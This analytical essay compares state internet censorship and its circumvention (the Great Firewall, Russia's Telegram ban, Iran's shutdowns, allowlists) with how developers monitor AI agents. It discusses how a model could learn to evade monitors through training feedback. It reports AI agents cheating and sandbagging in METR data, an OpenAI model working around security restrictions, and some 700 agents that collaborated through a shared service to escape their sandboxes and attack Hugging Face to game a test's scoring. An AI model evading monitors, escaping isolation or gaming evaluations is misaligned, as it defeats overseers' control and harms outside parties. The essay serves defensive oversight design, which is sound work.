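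In Nasr and colleagues' simulations, the censor scored 100 points for each user it cut off and minus 500 for each agent it lost. Leaving aside smaller terms in the score, it would sacrifice an agent to block a proxy with six users but not one with four. A censor that coordinated its agents in this way blocked proxies much more successfully than one that blocked every address as soon as it found it. If the distributor added no new proxies, even the simplest censor eventually found a large share of the existing ones.

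Nine years later, Fares, Fulsundar and Hopper (2026), in *The Game Has Changed*, let the simulated censor watch traffic as well. One version of the censor started with the proxies its agents had received, looked for other people using them, then looked for other proxies those people used. By searching this way for four time steps before blocking, it found almost every proxy that the scoring system had handed out. It also blocked about half of the innocent servers, even though its test wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of innocent connections at each step.

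Another version had no agents. It counted suspicious connections to each server and blocked any server with at least three in three steps. Ten steps after it started, only about 2 percent of users could still connect, even with a test that missed 10 percent of proxy connections and flagged 1 percent of innocent ones.

Fares and colleagues then simulated Snowflake, a Tor system in which volunteers' browsers serve as short-lived proxies. Snowflake gives each user any available compatible proxy, without trying to screen out spies. In the simulation, a quarter of the proxies left at every step. Against the censor that followed trails, more than 95 percent of users could still connect after 360 steps. Against the censor that counted connections, about 94 percent of users who had to wait for a proxy got one within two steps.

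Snowflake did well in the simulation because a censor's information about it soon goes out of date. If a quarter of proxies leave at each step, only 0.75⁴, or 32 percent, of the proxies a censor knows about will still be running four steps later. But the simulation assumes that at least as many new proxies as new users join, and that the censor can only block servers. Real censors have disrupted Snowflake by recognising its traffic instead.

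Replacing proxies quickly is also getting cheaper. *CensorLess* (Kang, Sheffey and colleagues, 2026) runs proxies as small cloud programs whose addresses keep changing. It puts the cost of 300 such proxies at less than $3.50 a day, at least 97 percent below that of the previous cheapest system.

### What each side can learn about the other

Most circumvention tools are public, so a censor can download one and test it privately as often as it likes. Censors' systems are secret, so tool makers can usually study them only by sending traffic through the censor's equipment, where the censor may notice.

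Researchers can still learn a lot about a censor's systems from the outside. Bock and co-authors concluded from the Great Firewall's responses to manipulated packets that it runs separate software, with its own bugs, for each type of traffic it censors. Leaks occasionally provide a more direct view. Hussain and colleagues report that leaked code from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with ties to the Great Firewall, identifies circumvention tools by the sizes and directions of their packets.

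When blocking is visible, an evader can see the result of each test. The 2021 detector blocked packets if the number of 1 bits fell between two limits. With 400-bit packets and reliable results, an evader could find each limit in about eight tests by halving the remaining range each time, so finding both would take about 16 connections.

In fact the firewall blocked only 26.3 percent of the connections that its rules covered, perhaps to save computing power and reduce collateral damage, so one successful connection was weak evidence that a packet was permitted. With Wu and colleagues' limit of 25 attempts per packet, the chance of mistaking a forbidden packet for a permitted one was 0.737²⁵, or about 1 in 2,000. The 16 tests could then take up to 400 connections, which is still easy for a computer. Random enforcement slowed the researchers down but didn't keep the rules secret, and it let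 nearly three-quarters of forbidden connections through on the first attempt.

### Feedback for AI agents

An AI developer can reveal its tests in the same way. If a monitor stops an agent immediately after each suspicious action, the agent can learn which actions trigger the monitor. Many agents keep no memory between sessions, which limits this learning, but shared notes or long sessions would let them accumulate the information.

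Training could be a bigger source of feedback. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever a monitor flags its behaviour, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. The monitor flags nothing in either case, so training can reward either. The model needn't understand the monitor or intend to deceive it. Geneva doesn't understand censors, but it finds ways past them in a few hours by trying many strategies and keeping those that work. Training also tries many variations, in far less time than the months people take to find and fix a problem.

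A developer can do the same thing by accident, even without using the monitor in training. If it trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, it may be choosing the one that is best at avoiding them.

One remedy is to delay the response. When China's censor blocked a whole batch of bridges days after their release, the timing revealed little about how it had found them, and Fifield needed a special experiment to find out. A developer could likewise record suspicious behaviour, let a harmless session finish and review it later alongside other sessions. It shouldn't wait when an agent is about to cause serious harm. It could then rely on fixed limits, such as denying access to important systems, which work even if the agent knows about them. This could keep the monitor's subtler judgements private.

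A developer could also vary the response, by choosing at random which sessions get a closer review or by switching between monitors, but this helps less. The Great Firewall's example suggests that randomness multiplies the number of attempts an evader needs but doesn't stop it from learning. Training can supply a very large number of attempts, so random enforcement would be a weak defence during training.

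Developers can address the training problem more directly by keeping at least one held-out monitor, whose verdicts never affect training, and comparing its flag rate with that of the monitor used in training. Suppose both monitors initially flag 2 percent of sessions, and the training monitor's rate then falls to 0.1 percent. If the held-out monitor's rate also falls sharply, the model has probably improved. If it stays at 2 percent, the model has more likely learned to avoid the training monitor.

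This works only if the two monitors miss different things. Geneva's results are encouraging, since strategies that usually worked in China failed completely in Kazakhstan. But Hussain and colleagues note that changes designed to fool one traffic classifier can also fool others. Two monitors built from the same model and given similar instructions might miss the same things.

A held-out monitor also becomes less useful each time the developer acts on its results. Suppose a version of the model that hides its misbehaviour has a 10 percent chance of passing the monitor. If the developer rejects each version that fails and trains another with the same problem, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The developer should therefore use the monitor sparingly, count the failures, and look for the cause of each one before training again.

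Finally, a developer can watch for agents that are searching for a monitor's limits. Such an agent would probably make a series of attempts that come close to those limits, which could expose it just as failed connections exposed Geneva's users. One refused action is weak evidence, because ordinary agents often try things that don't work. A series of slightly different attempts at the same forbidden action is stronger evidence, but the developer can see it only by keeping a record for each agent across sessions.

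## What does wrongful blocking cost the watcher?

A monitor that no agent has learned to evade can still be useless if it flags too much innocent work. Censors have the same problem. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) lists among the drawbacks for a censor the innocent traffic it blocks, the forbidden traffic it misses, the equipment and staff it needs, and the trust it loses. When forbidden traffic is rare, the harm from blocking innocent traffic can easily outweigh the other drawbacks.

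### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a developer's agents run 10 million sessions, and 1,000 of them contain something the developer would want to stop. The monitor catches 90 percent of those sessions and wrongly flags 0.6 percent of the rest. It flags 900 bad sessions and about 60,000 harmless ones, so a reviewer who opens a flagged session has a 1.5 percent chance of finding anything wrong.

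| False positive rate | Bad sessions flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | Innocent sessions per bad one | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 500,000 | 556 | 41,700 hours |
| 0.6% | 900 | 60,000 | 67 | 5,100 hours |
| 0.01% | 900 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 160 hours |

This is the base-rate problem, where the base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, here 1 in 10,000. If a monitor catches most bad sessions, its false alarms will outnumber its real ones unless its false positive rate is about as low as the base rate. A test that correctly clears 99.4 percent of innocent sessions has a false positive rate of 0.6 percent, which is 60 times too high.

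The ratio of innocent to bad sessions among those flagged also affects whether it makes sense to act on an alarm. At a false positive rate of 0.6 percent, a developer that stops every flagged session gains only if the benefit of stopping one bad session exceeds the harm of stopping 67 innocent ones. At 5 percent, the benefit must exceed the harm of stopping 556 innocent sessions.

In October 2025 METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, released 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. In some records the agent cheats, and in others it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, METR's best monitors caught 87 percent of the cheating and 78 percent of the sandbagging. METR chose that rate because it produced roughly as many false alarms as its researchers could check while evaluating a new model.

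That works for METR because it examines relatively few runs. In 1,000 innocent runs, a 5 percent rate produces 50 false alarms, which one person could check in an afternoon. In 10 million innocent sessions, it produces half a million. METR sees "significant room for improvement" where a watcher can tolerate very few false positives. Making the monitors less sensitive may not be simple, because they scored each record from 0 to 10 but rarely gave intermediate scores, which left few places to set a stricter threshold.

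The figures may also overstate how well the monitors would do in ordinary use, where an agent might be subtler. METR had instructed the agents to misbehave in most of the sandbagging examples, and the misbehavior was often obvious. On the other hand, METR put little effort into improving its monitors' instructions and expected better ones to help.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced far fewer alarms. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that in five months the system examined tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. Even if every moderate alert was false, the false positive rate at that level was below 0.01 percent, and there were few enough alerts for people to review them all. But nobody knows how many bad sessions the system missed,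 and any watcher can reduce alarms by requiring stronger evidence.

### Testing fewer connections

The 0.6 percent in the middle row of the table is the estimated false positive rate of the Great Firewall's 2021 detector. Wu and colleagues suspect that the base-rate problem explains why the firewall didn't apply its rules everywhere.

To find out where the firewall did apply them, they sent random data from China to servers around the world. Of the 5.5 million addresses that gave a clear result, 98 percent were unaffected. Most of the affected addresses belonged to companies that rent servers to individual customers, such as DigitalOcean and Linode, where people often set up proxies. Addresses at Akamai and Cloudflare, which deliver other companies' websites, were largely unaffected. Within a provider's network, the firewall usually monitored either all of a block of neighbouring addresses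 or none of it.

A censor can raise the base rate by testing only the connections most likely to lead to proxies. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million connections lead to proxies, all of them on rented servers, and that a tenth of ordinary connections also go to rented servers. If the censor tests only connections to rented servers, its false alarms fall from 60,000 to 6,000, and it still catches 900 proxy connections. It would catch fewer only if proxies moved to other kinds of servers.

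The firewall acted on only 26.3 percent of matching connections, but this sampling doesn't improve the ratio of innocent to proxy connections blocked. In the example, the censor would stop about 237 proxy connections and 1,578 innocent ones, which is still nearly seven innocent connections for each proxy connection. Sampling does reduce the number of innocent connections blocked, though people who connect often are more likely to be blocked at least once than people who connect rarely.

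The firewall had a 26 percent chance of stopping a single connection. People who use a proxy connect to it repeatedly, and if the chance was independent each time, the firewall had about a 95 percent chance of stopping at least one of ten connections (1 − 0.737¹⁰). After stopping a connection, it blocked that computer from the same port on the server for three minutes, so a regular user kept losing access, while someone who made one odd-looking connection usually noticed nothing.

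This spares innocent people only if their traffic rarely matches the rules. Many false positives recur, because a program that opens every connection with the same bytes will match every time. In Wu and colleagues' sample, the two most common openings accounted for 9 percent of the connections that the firewall would have blocked wrongly. Anyone using a program that sent those openings to a watched server would soon have lost access too. Such regular errors are also easy to correct, since the censor could remove that 9 percent by exempting two short strings of bytes.

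A developer that closely reviews a random 26 percent of sessions has the same 95 percent chance of looking at one or more of ten bad sessions, though it may not recognise what it sees. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find habits but a poor way to find an agent that does serious harm once, because the developer would miss that session about three times in four. Automated monitors can cover almost everything, as OpenAI's did according to *How we monitor internal coding agents*, so developers can reserve sampling for human review, where time is scarcer. A developer also keeps its logs. If a sampled session reveals a new kind of misbehaviour, the developer can search the sessions it skipped, whereas a censor can rarely store all the traffic it has let through.

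### Hiding behind services a censor needs

Evaders can deliberately make wrongful blocks hurt the censor more. Fifield stresses that collateral damage means harm the censor feels. A censor may not care if blocking one website takes down a hundred others, provided they are in a foreign language and no official or professional in the country depends on them. GitHub, where programmers share code, is the usual counterexample. It hosts circumvention software, but as of 2017 China had never blocked it for more than a few days, apparently because Chinese programmers couldn't work without it.

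A tool that perfectly imitates a protocol is therefore safe only if the censor wants to keep that protocol working. Fifield recommends never calling a tool "unblockable" and instead stating what a censor would have to give up to block it. Censors differ in whether they can tolerate that loss.

The VPN Gate project used this idea to protect its public list of proxies from blocking. It mixed in the addresses of important servers, including ones that deliver Windows updates. A censor that copied the list straight into its blocklist would have cut its own country's computers off from those servers.

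Domain fronting, the technique behind Tor's meek transport, is a more ambitious version. It hides a proxy behind a content delivery network, a service that delivers many customers' websites from the same machines, so the censor sees only the name of a permitted site. The proxy's address doesn't have to be secret, because blocking it could also block many of the country's websites, so meek users didn't need to find a secret bridge.

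But domain fronting turned out to depend as much on cloud companies' willingness to help as on any censor's tolerance for collateral damage. In April 2018 Google and Amazon both stopped allowing it on their networks. Meduza's *Russia's state censor blocks hundreds of thousands of IP addresses* (2018) reports that earlier that month Amazon had asked Zello, a walkie-talkie app banned in Russia, to stop using its servers to get around the ban. A cloud company earns little from helping someone evade censorship, and it risks having its other customers blocked. Fifield's model already allowed for a censor that puts pressure on companies abroad.

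### Russia's attempt to block Telegram

The same month, Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, showed how much damage a censor might accept. Telegram, a messaging app with about 15 million Russian users, had refused to give the security service its encryption keys. On 13 April 2018, a Moscow court approved a ban, and Roskomnadzor began blocking the app three days later.

When Russia's regulator tried to block Telegram in 2018, Telegram kept moving between addresses in Amazon's and Google's clouds, so the regulator blocked whole ranges at a time. The regulator's head told a newspaper that it started with 9,000 of Telegram's own addresses and then blocked about 600,000 linked to Amazon, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Regulator Blocks Over 2 Million Amazon, Google IP Addresses* (2018). One range held more than a million Google addresses. Meduza's *Russia's federal censor blocks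 millions of IP addresses in crackdown on Telegram* (2018) put the total blocked at almost 16 million on 17 April, when many users could still open the app.

The total reached 18 million, according to *The Telegram ban* (Ermoshina and Musiani, 2021), which draws on interviews with 23 Russian engineers, Internet providers, journalists and activists. The paper cites an analysis by the engineer Leonid Evdokimov, who found that Telegram was using just 18 of three million blocked Amazon addresses. That is about 167,000 wrongly blocked addresses for each correct one, a far worse ratio than any in the table above.

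Russians had trouble reaching YouTube, Google Translate and Android's notification service. Viber, a competitor of Telegram, reported failed calls. Even the Russian companies Yandex and VKontakte had partial outages. Courthouse News reported that language schools and car dealerships had lost their web services, and that the regulator's head admitted shutting down networks used by unrelated, law-abiding companies. The regulator's hotline received more than 46,000 complaints. A property company that sued put its losses at five million roubles after ten days without its website.

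Evdokimov also showed how loosely the regulator controlled its own blocklist. In May he made the number of blocked addresses rise and fall so that a public graph spelled out "Digital Resistance" in Morse code. The regulator then removed expired domain names from the list, and the number of blocked addresses fell from 15 million to 11 million.

The block did very little to Telegram. Some small providers quietly ignored the order, and the app's Russian audience doubled to about 30 million by June 2020. *In memoriam* (Pigman, 2020) notes that the head of the regulator and several ministries stayed active on Telegram. The regulator had cut its list of blocked addresses to around 650,000 by the time it lifted the ban on 18 June 2020.

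The evidence is mixed on whether collateral damage defeated the ban. The regulator accepted enormous damage for weeks, and its head kept his job in a government reshuffle the next month, although businesses were losing money and suing. Pigman isn't certain why the ban ended two years later. He mentions a repeal bill whose sponsors argued that the authorities were using Telegram to inform citizens about the coronavirus and that an ineffective ban damaged the state's prestige.

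The damage did limit the blocking, since the regulator withdrew most of the blocks long before it withdrew the ban. But the people who decided on the blocks weren't the ones harmed by them, so the harm took time to influence the decision. Fortune (2020) describes an earlier case, in which the authorities blocked a Russian news site about electronic publishing in 2012 only because it shared an address with a banned site.

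### Which networks shield Snowflake?

Snowflake relies on similar protection, but spreads it over more than 100,000 proxies run by volunteers. Blocking them all should also block a large part of the Internet. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (Chen, Bocovich and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that would really hurt a censor.

For 48 days in May and June 2025, two programs posed as users and repeatedly requested proxies from Snowflake's broker, the service that matches users with volunteers. They never completed a connection, so the proxies stayed free for real users. The programs collected more than 21,000 proxy addresses in almost 1,000 networks, each run by a single company or institution. The researchers ranked the networks by how often their proxies appeared and checked which popular websites each network hosted.

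Blocking the top 1 percent of networks would have removed about 30 percent of the proxies. It would have affected about 2.5 percent of the world's million most popular websites, but none of the top 100. Blocking the top 5 percent of networks would have removed more than half the proxies, still without affecting the top 100 websites.

This is mostly because of where the volunteers live. About 83 percent of the proxies were on the networks of Internet providers, which mainly connect homes, and nearly half were in Germany. Few websites run from people's homes, so a censor could block these networks and leave most of the web working. Damage rose sharply only when the blocklist included the big cloud companies. Adding Amazon's main network raised the share of the top 100 sites affected from 1.4 to 5.5 percent, and adding Cloudflare's later raised it from 8.2 to 17.8 percent.

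The count of websites leaves out the harm from blocking video calls, games and file sharing, which often connect one home directly to another. Chen and colleagues left that harm for later work. Also, the world's most popular websites may not be the ones that matter most to a particular government.

Removing 30 percent of proxies would have a limited effect on users, because a user who gets a blocked proxy can ask for another. If every proxy were equally likely to be assigned, each request would succeed 70 percent of the time, and users would need an average of 0.43 extra attempts (0.3/0.7). If half the proxies were removed, they would need an average of one extra attempt.

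To do serious harm, the censor would have to go much further. Chen and colleagues estimated that if the censor blocked every address their programs had seen, users would need about 25 extra attempts. The censor would have to keep collecting addresses, since a list frozen on one day covered 79 percent of the next day's proxies but only about 65 percent two weeks later. Blocking every network in which a proxy had appeared would force users to make more than 1,000 extra attempts, but those networks include Amazon's, so the censor would also lose much of the web. The prospect of that loss still protects Snowflake from the broader block.

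Snowflake's broker is better protected than the proxies, because users can still reach it through domain fronting, which some services continue to permit.

### What can a developer afford to interrupt?

Applying Fifield's test to AI agents means asking which work the developer itself would miss if it were blocked. Long unattended jobs are an obvious candidate. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and expects finished work by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A false alarm at midnight could waste the night. Urgent repairs to a live system are another candidate, since every minute of delay prolongs the outage. For an AI company, the most valuable work may be research on its next model.

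These are also jobs in which an agent needs broad access and innocent work looks most like misbehaviour. Repairing a system may involve using passwords, deleting files and stopping other programs. If the monitor disrupted this work too much, a developer might be tempted to exempt it. A misbehaving agent could then hide in the exempted work, much as proxies hid behind a content delivery network.

Developers are evidently willing to interrupt some valuable work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal use of an unreleased model after it had worked around security restrictions. The model could work for long periods and had disproved a mathematical conjecture from 1946. OpenAI restored limited access once it had added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately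 cautious, and the company has since been tuning them to cut unnecessary interruptions. That is sensible if it removes only false alarms, but OpenAI will get complaints from users about every false alarm and none about the misses that nobody notices.

False alarms and missed attacks also affect different people. A false alarm takes up the user's time and the reviewer's attention, while the victim of a missed attack may be an outsider. In Russia, the regulator could block too much because others bore the harm. A developer may instead block too little, because its customers feel the interruptions and strangers bear part of the risk.

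Too many alarms can also make a watcher miss real threats. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve each command that might be risky, and they approved 97 percent of the requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

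The testers had no code of their own at stake, and trained reviewers might do much better. But if the people checking the 60,900 flagged sessions in the earlier example were only as alert as those testers, they would recognise about 120 of the 900 bad ones, reducing the overall detection rate from 90 percent to 12 percent.

A second automated check can remove most false alarms before anyone sees them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that first makes a fast yes-or-no judgement, tuned to err towards blocking. If that flags an action, the same model checks it again with more careful reasoning. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the fast check wrongly flagged 8.5 percent, and the careful one reduced that to 0.4 percent. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 real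 cases, so the true rate could easily be 10 or 30 percent.

If the same rates held for the 10 million sessions, the fast check would flag 934 bad sessions and 850,000 innocent ones. The slower, more careful check would then leave 830 bad sessions and 40,000 innocent ones flagged. The developer would miss 104 bad sessions that the fast check had caught, but would avoid 810,000 false alarms and run the careful check on less than a tenth of the sessions. There would still be 48 false alarms for each bad session caught, too many for people to examine closely.

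Anthropic also limits the disruption from each false alarm. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A person steps in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, which also limits how much the agent can learn from being refused. Anthropic's rates are for single actions, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the session. With 200 checked actions, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55 percent. If every alarm ended the session, the agent would be of little use for long jobs. Because a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, stopping a dangerous action is probably worth 48 retries, even where it wouldn't be worth 48 abandoned sessions.

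OpenAI's monitor pauses the session and lets the user resume it if the alarm was false. False alarms therefore do little harm, but the decision falls to someone who wants the work finished and may have approved dozens of harmless requests that day. A developer could let users resume after minor alarms and send serious ones to reviewers who lose nothing when the session stops.

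## What happens when only approved traffic is allowed?

Most of a censor's difficulties come from having to recognise evaders. A censor can avoid them by using an allowlist, which blocks everything except the items on it. A new proxy then fails on its first connection, even if the censor has never heard of it, and so does traffic disguised to resemble no known protocol. The analysis site Re: Russia describes this change as a shift from "negative" to "positive" filtering.

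The censor must now list everything legitimate, and anything legitimate it leaves out becomes a false positive. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 connections lead to proxies. If the list covers 90 percent of the innocent connections, the censor blocks nearly all the proxies but also 990 innocent connections, about ten for every proxy.

Even a fairly complete allowlist can break a lot of ordinary activity, because one task often needs several destinations. If the list covers 95 percent of the destinations people need, an app that depends on ten of them, chosen independently, has about a 60 percent chance of working fully (0.95¹⁰). With twenty, the chance falls to about 36 percent.

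### Iran's shutdowns

Iran was well placed to try allowing only approved traffic. Most of its international traffic passes through a gateway run by one state company, and it has spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, a domestic network that can run without the rest of the Internet.

Iran's earlier shutdowns were cruder. During protests in November 2019, the authorities mainly withdrew routes, the announcements that tell other networks how to reach Iranian addresses. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) found in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* that the share of the country's address blocks with a visible route fell from 85 to 55 percent. IODA, a project that measures Internet outages, calls route withdrawal a "blunt force" tool in *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*. A network without a route has no connection at all,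 so the method allows no exceptions.

In September 2022 the authorities cut only mobile networks, and only at night, for a total of roughly 100 hours over about two weeks. Fixed lines stayed on, which limited the economic and political damage.

Iran turned to allowlisting in June 2025, during the war with Israel. The routes stayed in place, but the gateway let through only approved services and protocols. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that international traffic fell by about 90 percent, although circumvention tools still gave millions of Iranians partial access. Anonymous, Niere and colleagues (*Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*) happened to be testing the censor from a rented server inside the country. Shortly before the cut, they found that it had started to block every connection that used QUIC, a newer web protocol, so it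 seems to have closed some ways around the allowlist in advance.

The shutdown of 8 January 2026, again during protests, went much further. It took down the domestic network, text messages, many landlines and even the special SIM cards that exempt officials from filtering. IODA, which constantly sends test messages to networks around the world, received only about 3 percent of the usual responses from Iran. Project Ainita, which follows the Iranian Internet, thought the authorities had acted in a rush. Filterwatch, a group that monitors Iranian Internet policy, thinks they deliberately put containment ahead of the economy.

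Either way, they couldn't sustain the blackout for long. Text messages came back on 15 and 16 January, and domestic services such as ride-hailing followed by the 17th. Google Search returned on the 18th, while most of the foreign Internet remained unavailable. Filterwatch cites reports that the blackout was costing about 5 trillion tomans a day and threatening the livelihoods of 10 million people, but it also lists political pressure among the reasons for the change. Wider access returned on 27 January, but in mid-February traffic was still at 59 percent of its earlier level.

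On 28 February, the United States and Israel launched airstrikes on Iran, and the government cut off the global Internet again, this time until 26 May. The domestic network kept running. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) again put responsiveness at about 3 percent. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka counted individual computers visible from abroad and found 10,000 to 11,000, about 1 percent of the usual 935,000. They date the start of the shutdown to 1 March, but their data show signs of partial blocking a day earlier.

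IODA cites an estimate by the fact-checking site FactNameh that this shutdown cost the economy about $40 million a day, which would come to roughly $3.5 billion over 88 days. The January blackout, which blocked almost everything, began to ease after about a week, while this one, which let approved traffic through, lasted twelve weeks. Keeping banks, shops and government offices running made a long shutdown sustainable, at least for the state.

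Long national internet shutdowns are unusual. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) found that 83 percent of national shutdowns lasted a day or less, while still-active blocks on particular services had a median age of more than 900 days. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the second figure leaves out blocks that had already ended. But it fits the idea that governments can tolerate a blocklist for years and a national shutdown only briefly.

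### Russia's white lists

Russia adopted allowlisting in a similar way. In spring 2025 its authorities began switching off mobile Internet, officially to defend against Ukrainian drones, which can navigate or send data over mobile networks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a related rule that denied foreign SIM cards mobile Internet for their first 24 hours in the country. At first the shutdowns stopped even the most popular services. In September 2025 the government published a "white list" of sites that would keep working, including its own services portal, the technology company Yandex and the social network VKontakte.

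Allowing approved traffic made it easier to extend the blocking. Moscow lost mobile Internet for much of March 2026. A source at the digital ministry told the newspaper RBC that this was a test of blocking everything not on the approved list, according to The Moscow Times' *In Moscow, a Week of Mobile Internet Shutdowns* (2026). The Internet analyst Mikhail Klimarev thought at the time that fears of permanent white lists were premature. By August, *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) described the lists as a fact of everyday life across central Russia.

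Aris and Meduza's *Kommersant* (2026) both report figures from Vigo, a company that makes network-monitoring tools, which analysed about a billion mobile sessions.

| Region | Unrestricted mobile sessions, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moscow and its surrounding region | 49% |
| Central Federal District, average | 30.5% |
| Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod border regions | 12% |

The number of connections in white-list mode had risen by 31 percent since January.

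People responded by using mobile Internet less. CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026) reports that mobile traffic in the first half of 2026 was down more than 40 percent from a year earlier in four regions, and down 30 percent in Moscow. These figures come from one mobile operator, and some of the traffic presumably moved to home connections. CNews reported that the national fall for the whole year might exceed 10 percent.

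The list also had obvious gaps. In late July, CNews found that none of the four largest mobile operators gave access in white-list mode to Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, which has more than 100 million customers. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that even approved services sometimes failed. A list of websites also doesn't automatically include everything that depends on a mobile connection, and the same article reports that some lifts stopped working during outages.

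By November the list had 900 entries. The digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said technical limits would soon stop it from growing, according to Lenta.ru's *В Минцифры назвали число включенных в «белый список» сайтов* (2026). He didn't explain the limits, but they mean the government can't correct every omission by adding another site.

### Pressure for exceptions

Anyone left off an allowlist has a reason to lobby for a place on it. In Russia, a site needs a proposal from a federal ministry and approval from the security agencies to get on the list. CNews' *Власти разрабатывают единые понятные правила, по которым сайты попадут в «белый список»* (2026) reports that businesses complained so often about the opaque process that the digital ministry began writing common rules. Mobile operators had also made their own lists, to which they could add their partners and their own services, so the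 sites a Russian could reach depended partly on their operator.

Iran made exceptions for people as well as for services. Filterwatch describes merchants at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce who had to prove their identity in person, register their Internet address and sign a pledge of good conduct. On 14 April 2026, during the long shutdown, the government introduced "Internet Pro", which gave officials and authorised businesses unfiltered access.

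Such exceptions weaken the official reason for the restriction. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026), a review of Iranian posts on X, reports that users asked why some agencies stayed connected if security really required cutting everyone off. The review flags two of the three posts as possibly coordinated, but the complaint predates them.

Exceptions also weaken the restriction, because exempt people can share their access. If each of 1,000 exempt people quietly connects ten others, 11,000 people are online. The censor could watch the 1,000 closely, which is much easier than watching a whole country, but these are the people whose work it least wants to interrupt.

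### Leaks through approved services

During Iran's June 2025 shutdown, GitHub stayed reachable through an approved address, and Iranians used it to talk to one another, mostly about how to get around the restrictions. During another blackout in January 2026, some people told Filterwatch they had seen proxy settings in the comments under articles on state-approved news sites. Most circumvention tools failed in that blackout, but a few had minor successes.

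In both cases the censor had approved a service for one purpose, and people used it for another. Both services let one user write something that another could read. A censor can approve a news site for its articles and forget that it has a comments section.

Websites often share machines, so approving one site's address can also admit other sites on the same machine. Russia's security service complained that proxy services were operating on the infrastructure of approved sites. In August 2026 the digital ministry wrote to hosting companies and content delivery networks asking them to move approved sites to separate ranges of addresses. The aim, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026), was to stop organisations without approval from using those addresses.

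This separation targets the arrangement that protected Tor's meek transport, in which forbidden traffic shares machines with services a censor needs. If hosting companies comply, the censor can block a proxy without also blocking approved sites. But foreign companies have less reason to comply than Russian ones, and separation doesn't help when an approved site changes its behaviour. A source told RBC that a company might register as an online shop and later offer a VPN. The censor would have to keep inspecting approved sites, which is some of the detection work the list was meant to avoid.

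### Connections outside the censor's reach

An allowlist can filter only traffic that passes through the watcher's equipment. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that some computers that seemed to have stayed online through Iran's shutdown had never been behind its gateway. Some were abroad, in networks that databases wrongly placed in Iran. ArvanCloud, a hosting network, was reachable almost entirely through foreign locations. Among the operators whose routes they classified, about 1,650 of the 7,150 computers that stayed visible were in networks with foreign routes. Even the 1 percent figure therefore overstates how much got through.

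Satellite connections are a more serious gap for the censor. A Starlink terminal sends traffic to SpaceX's satellites without going through an Iranian operator. Filterwatch reports that terminals inside Iran gave thousands of people internet access in January 2026, though Anonymous and colleagues note that the 2026 shutdowns also disrupted satellite access.

On 30 September 2026, Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the Internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab doubts that he was announcing a plan. A power cut would also stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, and Starlink terminals with batteries might keep working. He may have wanted to discourage people from buying terminals. Still, he conceded that a censor can't enforce a list of approved traffic on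 a connection it doesn't carry.

### Permission lists for AI agents

Developers commonly give each AI agent an allowlist, a set of permitted tools and network destinations. They often run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what its actions can affect. The developer doesn't have to recognise every harmful website if the agent can reach only one internal server.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them joined the attack.

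The agents were being tested on their ability to exploit software flaws. Their sandboxes were supposed to have no access to the open Internet, but agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that supplied it. The isolation depended on agents using this service only to get software, and on the service using its own Internet connection only to download that software.

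Both assumptions failed. The agents used the service to leave one another messages, and then exploited flaws in it to reach the Internet. METR notes that the service wasn't designed to keep its users apart. As with GitHub in Iran, the watcher had approved the service for one purpose, but it also let users write things that others could read. A group of 1,200 agents contains about 719,000 possible pairs. OpenAI hadn't connected any pair directly, but a single shared service could link them all.

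The agents seem to have started looking for a way around the restrictions because they were stuck. OpenAI's technical report traces the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and asked other agents for it. OpenAI's restrictions had unintentionally made some tasks impossible. The July test had a related problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

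METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass without solving it. They were pursuing a score and the restrictions were in the way, so their behavior doesn't imply that they wanted freedom from oversight.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

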